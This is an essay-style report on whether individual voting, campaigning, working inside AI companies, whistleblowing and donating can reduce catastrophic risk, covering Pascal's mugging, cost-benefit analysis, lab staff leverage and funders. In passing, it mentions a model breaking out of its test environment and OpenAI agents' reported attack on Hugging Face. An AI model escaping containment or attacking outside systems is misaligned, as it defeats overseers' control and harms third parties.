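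The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a minimum for the chance that one vote decides the result in simpler elections with a single count. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses it in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). The minimum is roughly twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, it is 1 in 2.5 million. That 20% is spread over about half a million different winning totals, from a bare majority to every vote. If the probabilities rise to one peak and then fall, a near-tie is at least as likely as those totals are on average.

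The minimum is reassuring only if the underdog has a real chance of winning. Gelman notes that a tie in California, where 15 to 20 million people would vote for president, was far less likely than 1 in 20 million.

A single vote can matter even if a close result leads to a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Norm Coleman led by 215 votes after the first count, but Al Franken won by 312 after recounts and a court case. Suppose that such disputes give a candidate who is 500 votes behind no chance of winning, a candidate who is 500 ahead a certain win, and everyone in between a chance that rises steadily. Each extra vote in that range adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of winning, but it does so at about a thousand margins instead of one, so its expected effect is about the same as it would be without recounts.

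A 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote hardly justifies voting for selfish reasons, but Aaron Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that it can justify voting out of concern for other people. In a larger country, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if the better candidate wins, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Gelman thinks voting is rational only for people who care about others, when an election matters a lot and looks close.

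Steelman argues in *The Paradox of Voting* that a vote "almost certainly will not affect the well-being of others", and that an hour of volunteering would probably do more good. He is right about the vote's likely effect, but whether the hour is better spent volunteering depends on what is at stake in the election.

If one candidate would lower the probability of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure), electing that candidate saves a million lives in expectation. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth about a sixtieth of a life, and a vote in New Mexico in 2008 about a tenth. For a voter who is only 60% sure which candidate is safer, these figures fall by four fifths, because a 40% chance of doing equal harm cancels out most of the benefit.

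### A million campaigners

In another invented example, a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a million people campaigning for limits on dangerous technology together lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That saves eight million lives in expectation, an average of eight per campaigner.

None of the campaigners could ever name the eight people. The campaign has a 99.9% chance of not changing whether the catastrophe happens, and if it does prevent one, probably nobody will know. When the campaigners decide whether to act, they don't have the feedback that a doctor or a firefighter gets.

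The average also depends on assumptions that a campaigner could easily get wrong.

| What the campaign does | Expected lives saved per campaigner |
|---|---|
| Certainly cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 8 |
| Has a 10% chance of cutting it by that much, and otherwise does nothing | 0.8 |
| Has a 10% chance of cutting it by that much and a 5% chance of raising it by as much | 0.4 |
| Has a 10% chance of cutting it by that much and a 15% chance of raising it by as much | −0.4 |

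A campaign that will probably fail can still be worth joining, unless it is more likely to backfire than to succeed, in which case working harder for it makes things worse. A campaign might backfire by tying safety so closely to one political party that the other party blocks every safety law. It might also win a weak rule that convinces the public the danger has passed, as the 1963 test ban did for many people.

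The average also differs from what one more campaigner adds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by floodwater. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Someone who takes the fourth place could claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. But if that person went elsewhere, they could save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would take their place on the platform. Taking the fourth place therefore means that ten fewer people are saved, even though dividing up the credit makes it look like the better choice.

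The last campaigner's contribution depends on how the campaign's effect grows with its size. If doubling the effect takes four times as many people, the millionth campaigner saves four lives in expectation, half the average, while the first 10,000 save about 80 each. But the effect can also grow faster than the number of campaigners. A movement too small for any politician to notice may gain more from its next thousand members than from its first thousand.

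### Small chances, small effects and thresholds

Parfit thought that people often make the mistake of ignoring chances or effects because they are small. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. But small chances add up, as they do with Torres's doomsday buttons. If there are 100 reactors with 100 parts each, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe within 100 days is more likely than not.

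In another of his cases, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, from which the men will drink equal shares. One person's pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he probably couldn't notice. But all the pints together give every man a full pint, and it would be strange if that were valuable while no single pint did any good.

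Many collective decisions change only when the number of people acting reaches a threshold. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sold. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has an expected effect of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after each sale.

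Mark Budolfson (2019) replies that real supply chains contain so much waste and spare stock that one purchase has almost no chance of changing how many chickens farmers raise. For example, a butcher who orders the same amount every week and throws away the leftovers won't change the order because of one customer. If Budolfson is right, the average effect of all purchases greatly overstates the expected effect of one.

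But spare stock often only moves the threshold. If the butcher reorders when ten chickens are left instead of none, somebody's purchase still triggers the order. Budolfson's objection is strongest when people have evidence that they are far from any threshold, and Kagan's reply is strongest when they have no idea how close they are.

Parliament considers British petitions for debate if they reach 100,000 signatures, so the chance that one signature makes the difference depends on how likely the final total is to be near that number. Someone who thinks the total is equally likely to be any number between 50,000 and 150,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of providing the deciding signature. This equals the whole effect divided evenly among the 100,000 signatures needed. If the petition has 30,000 signatures on its last day and is gaining a hundred a day, the chance is practically zero.

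Most politicians don't publish such a number, and a minister looking at a crowd from a window won't notice one extra person. But if a million protesters change the minister's mind, at least one of the steps from no protesters to a million must have an effect, though any particular step may have none. The average effect per protester is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about where a campaign stands, but someone who knows that a bill has 40 of the 56 votes it needs should use that information instead.

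### Should people ignore tiny probabilities?

Each of the million campaigners in the example has, on average, a one in a billion chance of preventing eight billion deaths. Some philosophers think nobody should act on chances that small. If any probability can matter when the stakes are large enough, a stranger could persuade someone to hand over their wallet by promising a big enough reward tomorrow. The victim would be almost certain the stranger was lying, but the stranger could always make up for that by promising a bigger reward. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*.

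Bradley Monton's solution, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The choice of cutoff matters a lot. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because people ignore that chance in everyday life. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Either cutoff would rule out voting for president in order to change the result. Monton thinks the cutoff is partly a personal matter, and his own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a little less likely than getting 50 tails in a row. With that cutoff, both the presidential vote and the one in a billion chance still count.

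In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters most morally. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives her estimates that a $10,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction this century from AI by 1 in 10 billion, from a pandemic by 1 in 50 trillion, and from an asteroid by 1 in 33,000 trillion. Only the asteroid figure is below Monton's own cutoff for ignoring a probability.

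Kosonen also thinks that people should consider what a group can do together. For example, an asteroid might be about to hit the Earth, and each of 10,000 defence stations might be able to fire a cheap missile with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping it. If every station ignores chances that small, none fires and the asteroid hits. If they all fire, the chance of stopping it is more than 99.99%. Similarly, she estimates that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is much harder to dismiss than the effect of one donation.

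A reader commenting on the summary asks why anyone should care about the group's chance, since nobody can choose for the whole group. The objection is good when success requires many people and most of them won't take part. One person who strikes alone may lose a job for nothing, even if a general strike would have worked. In the asteroid case, the simpler solution is for each station to take its own 1 in 1,000 chance seriously.

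Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends sometimes treating very low probabilities as zero because of limits on what people can know. This is easier to accept than a fixed cutoff. Polls and past elections support the estimate that a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, but no similar evidence supports a 1 in a quadrillion chance that a new theory will save the world. Gelman objects to treating all small chances alike, because a one in a million chance is a thousand times as large as a one in a billion chance.

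#### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the claim that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit is better than the certainty of a modest one. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

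Wilkinson agrees that this feels wrong, but he doesn't trust the feeling. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. If people can't feel the difference between those two probabilities, their feelings about much smaller ones are probably unreliable.

One of his arguments proceeds in small steps. Saving 1,000 lives with a probability of 99% seems better than saving one for certain. Saving a million with a probability of about 98% seems better still. Anyone who always accepts a 1% cut in the probability in exchange for a thousand times as many lives will, after 2,000 steps, prefer a chance of about 1 in 500 million of saving an enormous number of lives to saving one for certain. To avoid this, they have to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the one before.

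Another argument targets one way of avoiding fanaticism, which is to say that extra happy lives add less and less value as the total grows. On that view, the right choice today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nothing we do can affect them. A donor might need to know that number before choosing a charity. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this argument against two of the philosophers who have attacked it.

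According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney rejects the arguments that people must not act on tiny probabilities, but he doesn't conclude that they must. In his view, someone could reasonably choose either a certain rescue or a long shot.

This dispute mostly doesn't matter to people deciding whether to join an ordinary campaign, because the million campaigners together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the eight billion people they might save are already alive. It matters much more when a case depends on enormous numbers of future people. Kosonen's estimate for AI is a borderline case. On her cautious figures, $10,000 spent on AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving the eight billion people alive now, which is worth 0.8 lives. She assumes that the same amount would save 2.5 lives from malaria, so AI safety does more good only if future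 people count too.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and consider only disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

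Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. On average, an American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. These include developing vaccines in advance for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking American land-based missiles off high alert, and funding AI safety research. They assume that together these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

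Agencies base the dollar value of saving a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept them. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, $7 million, which makes the lives worth about $1.27 trillion. Agencies also give less weight to benefits that come later. At 7% a year, the highest discount rate the government uses, benefits that arrive after ten years are worth about half as much. That lowers the total to $646 billion, which is still more than one and a half times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and Shulman and Thornley's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

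The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have space to defend it fully, and only ask whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one out of every thousand worlds like ours. To achieve that cut, the measures would need to remove only about a twentieth of the risk if the total is 1.85%, but half of it if the total is 0.2%, which is much less believable. With the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, the programme is worth $400 billion only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 points.

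They have a safer argument for the programme's pandemic measures, one that doesn't require estimating the probability of something that has never happened. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect these measures to cost.

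Shulman and Thornley show what a government should fund, but they don't estimate how likely one person is to persuade it. Their figures can still give a value for r in the calculation. Cutting the risk of at least five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation. Someone who raises the whole programme's chance of adoption by one in a million therefore saves about five lives in expectation. The case for trying doesn't depend on infinite value or distant generations, but it does require one in a million to be a realistic estimate.

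### When a few people do most of the good

Some campaigners achieve far more than others. If the top 1% of the million campaigners accounted for 90% of the effect, each of those 10,000 people would save 720 lives in expectation, about 900 times as many as each of the other 990,000, who would save about 0.8.

The typical campaigner would still save most of a life, which is no less valuable because someone else saves 720. Someone deciding whether to join should compare joining with the best other use of their time. Comparing themselves with the leaders is useful only if they could become a leader.

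Often, people also don't know which group they will end up in. Before 1980, few would have guessed that Randall Forsberg would start the Nuclear Freeze. Someone with no idea whether they will be in the top 1% should expect to save eight lives, the average for everyone. For someone who has an hour a month and doesn't want to organise anything, 0.8 is a better estimate.

Dividing people into leaders and followers also makes the followers look less important than they are. A march needs both organisers and marchers, so each group can truthfully say that the whole effect depended on it, just as each of the 51 winning voters could say that the result depended on their vote. If half the marchers had stayed at home because they thought only the organisers mattered, the organisers would have achieved much less.

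## Working close to the decision-makers

In the imaginary country with one ruler, someone who could talk to only one person did about twelve times as much good by talking to the ruler as by talking to a voter. Some people who accept the concentration claim therefore try to get close to the decision-makers by advising a minister, joining an AI company or working in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. A few try to become decision-makers themselves, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI.

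### What gives staff leverage

Employees have power when their employer can't easily replace them. A venture capitalist argues in Brookings' *Researchers United* that this makes technical staff at AI companies far more powerful than most people realise. The early 2025 article repeats one technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since then, and it will matter less if AI takes over more of the research.

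Staff also have inside information. A tester may know weeks before the public that a model broke out of its test environment, and can tell a manager, a regulator or a journalist. And decision-makers need staff to carry out their orders. An engineer can refuse to start a training run, much as a missile officer can refuse to launch, though Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release.

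The threat to leave works best when many employees make it together. A company of 5,000 people can replace one engineer who quits, but it may not survive if half its staff leave.

### The OpenAI revolt

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman as a member of the board. Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

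The threat was credible because nearly all the employees joined in and Microsoft had offered every one of them a job. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

Staff therefore don't always use their power in favor of caution. Here they used it to defeat the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive. A law firm's later review concluded that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the employees weren't simply choosing speed over safety. But any future board that wants to remove a popular chief executive for recklessness will remember that the employees defeated this board.

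In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies did the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

A refusal achieves more if staff at the likely replacement refuse too. In 2026 the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist the military's pressure.

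### Pacing the Frontier

The largest attempt by AI staff to use their position to urge caution was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on 28 July by employees of several companies. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace this work, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The tools would presumably include ways to check how fast each company is going, as the inspector does in the race game.

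The employees' call for a slowdown had support from senior leaders. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Meta declined to comment, and Google hadn't replied when CNN published *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

Most employees didn't sign. The table gives Andrew Trask's rough count from the first day, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

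| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2026 statement requesting the means to slow down, while more than 90% had signed to bring back Altman in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, because in 2023 the whole company seemed about to collapse and everyone had a reason to take sides within days. But signing in 2026 was also a much smaller commitment, because nobody threatened to leave.

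The signatories didn't all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This could be useful if each company in the race would slow down once it was confident that the others would too.

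The statement's effect is hard to judge because it came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace AI development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects his remark to the attack, which he said had already forced OpenAI to pause training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thinks growing concern among staff contributed to the companies' pauses that summer.

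The American government has done much less than the signatories asked. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord might make each company more careful, but it doesn't create a way to slow them all down together. The federal office that tests AI models would be an obvious place to develop one. But it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and had no permanent leader in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

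### Resigning and speaking out

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in early September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to develop the technology first because no rival would be as careful.

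Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

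Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed. Few people would have noticed Coxon's warning if he had never worked at an AI company. Support from Hubinger and Marks also made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee.

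However, employees who resign give up their direct influence over the company's safety work. David Robinson, who left OpenAI by early October, had helped to draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Robinson's criticism reached a large audience, but someone else will oversee OpenAI's next safety report. Unlike objecting, resigning is something an employee can do only once, and each new resignation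 is likely to get less attention than the last.

#### Legal protection

Speaking out can also be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but the dangers that worried this group weren't illegal.

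Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may keep quiet in case objecting could get them fired.

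California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

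### Scientists who restrain their own field

Scientists sometimes have direct control over a danger because only they know how to create it. The clearest recent example is *mirror life*. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

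In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers stop trying, and that funders not support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. They didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

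One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Since then, scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the danger, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, though neither the committee nor the 38 scientists can enforce one. Researchers still disagree about which research should be allowed. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make useful drugs easier to produce but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium.

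An older example is the Asilomar conference of 1975. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how Paul Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No accident had happened, and the biologists thought direct harm unlikely. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The attendees then agreed on precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and these became the basis for American regulation.

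The conference had about 150 molecular biologists, a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and its agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were partly trying to avoid stricter outside rules. Experts may restrain themselves well on technical risks while keeping everyone else out of the larger questions.

Restraint required relatively little sacrifice in both cases. Berg's colleagues only had to wait until they agreed on rules. Few laboratories could work towards mirror life, no company depended on it, and its dangers were years away. By contrast, AI researchers who stop work give up large salaries, and their employers lose ground to rivals. The mirror life case is therefore encouraging for people in young fields with dangerous possibilities, but it's weak evidence that AI researchers could stop in the same way.

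### What policy staff think they can change

Advisers and officials can influence decisions before anyone else knows one is coming. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams asked 16 of them about this in late 2019 and 2020. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the British civil service, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies and non-profits.

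They had little faith in existing safeguards against catastrophe. Several thought governments would act only after a disaster, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. But they believed individuals could make a difference, mainly by choosing the words officials use to discuss a new problem. One thought people could rarely change anything once political positions had hardened. Another avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it scared senior leaders, and preferred to talk about "tail end risk mitigation".

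One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take a catastrophic risk seriously, though the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. The interviewee then helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the problem, which few voters could have achieved by writing letters.

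Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through trusted contacts, and people who work in policy have an obvious reason to believe their work matters. One interviewee said that a single conversation with a future adviser to a wealthy government might be the most influential thing he ever did, but that he would never know. The interviewees were much more hopeful about wording, budgets and institutions than about economic and strategic competition between countries, for which the study lists obstacles but no opportunities. If the race between companies and countries is the main cause of danger, improving the wording of a directive leaves most of the danger in place.

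### Objections to working on the inside

The most common objection is that somebody else would do the job anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a serious flaw, and that one tester has a 60% chance of reporting it while the next-best candidate has a 50% chance. If a report stops the release half the time, hiring the better tester lowers the chance of release by five percentage points, though that tester might feel responsible for 30.

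The reply is that a replacement may be equally skilled but less willing to object. A company can probably find another good engineer more easily than one who would also give up $2 million to speak freely. Nobody has measured how much individual employees matter, as Jones and Olken did for national leaders, so both sides are guessing. The objection also applies to researchers who make a company's models more powerful. If they are easy to replace, they do little harm by staying and little good by leaving.

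People may also gradually adopt their employer's outlook. They make friends at work, own shares in the company and hear its arguments every day. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned is evidence that they don't simply forget the danger. But people can stay frightened and still come to believe that their company has to build the technology before somebody worse does. They may be right, but an employee with valuable shares is badly placed to judge. Someone taking such a job can write down beforehand what would make them leave, show the list to a friend outside the industry, and save enough money to be able to quit.

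The hardest worry to answer is that safety work can speed up the technology it was meant to make safer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom cared mainly about safety, published a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which intensified the AI race. But today's models would be harder to control without something like it.

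Whether a job does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose that an extra year before some dangerous model arrived would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Bringing the model forward by one day would then add about 0.005 points. An employee whose work speeds it up by a day would have to make the model safer by more than that to do any good overall. Someone who protects a model from thieves or tests it for dangerous abilities can probably do this more easily than someone who makes training more efficient. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours similarly think that some roles at leading AI companies may be the best thing a person could do and that others may be extremely harmful.

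### How many people can do this

LinkedIn lists about 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or roughly one in every 300,000 people alive. Many of them sell products or run offices, and probably no more than several hundred have a direct say in whether a model is safe enough to release. The group that would advise a president during a nuclear alert is even smaller, and almost all of its members are senior officers or political appointees, so nobody can plan on joining it.

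Many more jobs exist one step further away. Legislators need staff who understand technical bills, and laboratories need people to manage safety. The White House accord should create work for auditors, and so would the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models undergo independent review. The bill had not had a hearing when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described it in September. Outside auditors may find it easier than employees to keep their own outlook, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason to please it.

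Someone who already has the right skills can apply in a few evenings and get a much better idea of their chances than general statistics give. Someone who needs to start a doctorate first would finish in the early 2030s. That may be too late to influence the first decisions about letting AI design its successors, but laboratories will still need safety staff and nuclear states will still need arms control experts.

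## Donating when a few funders dominate

People outside AI companies and high-security laboratories can still help fund efforts to make them safer. But a few very rich donors already pay for most of this work, so the effect of a small gift depends heavily on what those donors would have done without it.

### Who pays

Manifund, a website where people fund AI safety projects, keeps a list of the main philanthropic funders. The table uses the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

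| Funder of AI safety | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
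| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough, because some funders give through one another and the list leaves out governments. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its share is falling because the other funders' giving is growing faster than its own. But much of their growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November hadn't published the AI grants it was finalising in June.

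Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all causes, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants to 114 organisations in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz pays for $29 million of this, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the rest.

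Some of this wealth comes from the companies that the grantees study or criticise. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, although KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they have moved that stake into an undisclosed non-profit to avoid profiting from it.

Coefficient is also a major private funder of biosecurity. It gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave biosecurity roughly $2.4 million in 2025, about 7% of its $34 million total (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*).

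Nuclear risk gets much less philanthropic funding than AI safety. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, cites yearly totals from a grants database, which fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about 13 times the nuclear total for all of 2021. Governments spend far more than philanthropists on both biosecurity and nuclear security, but they rarely fund campaigns against their own policies.

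### When a main funder leaves

For decades the MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk. It gave $460 million over three decades and then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020 (MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*). It then made $30 million in final grants and left the field at the end of 2023. It had always meant the programme to be temporary, and a review concluded that it wouldn't reach its ambitious goals in time (MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*).

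MacArthur's final grants averaged $10 million a year, a large sum in a field that received $27.2 million in 2021. Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year even after counting new funders such as Longview (*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*). One grantee called MacArthur's decision to end the programme a blow (Arms Control Association, *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). MacArthur was closing four large programmes within a few years, and grantees said the nuclear field was having the most trouble (Inside Philanthropy, *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*). An evaluation that MacArthur published found that grantees had some notable successes, but that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, halfway through the final grants.

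MacArthur isn't responsible for the whole decline. Nuclear funding had already fallen to $33.5 million in 2020, the year before the foundation announced it was leaving. MacArthur also gave grantees more than two years' notice, which many funders don't do.

Suppose a charity gets $10 million a year from one funder, who has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If it instead got $1 million from each of ten such funders, it would lose the same amount on average, but its chance of losing at least half its budget in a year would fall from 10% to about 0.2%. This assumes the funders decide independently. They may not, because a stock market crash or a scandal can drive several away together. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, have learned not to rely too heavily on one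 funder. One of their main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

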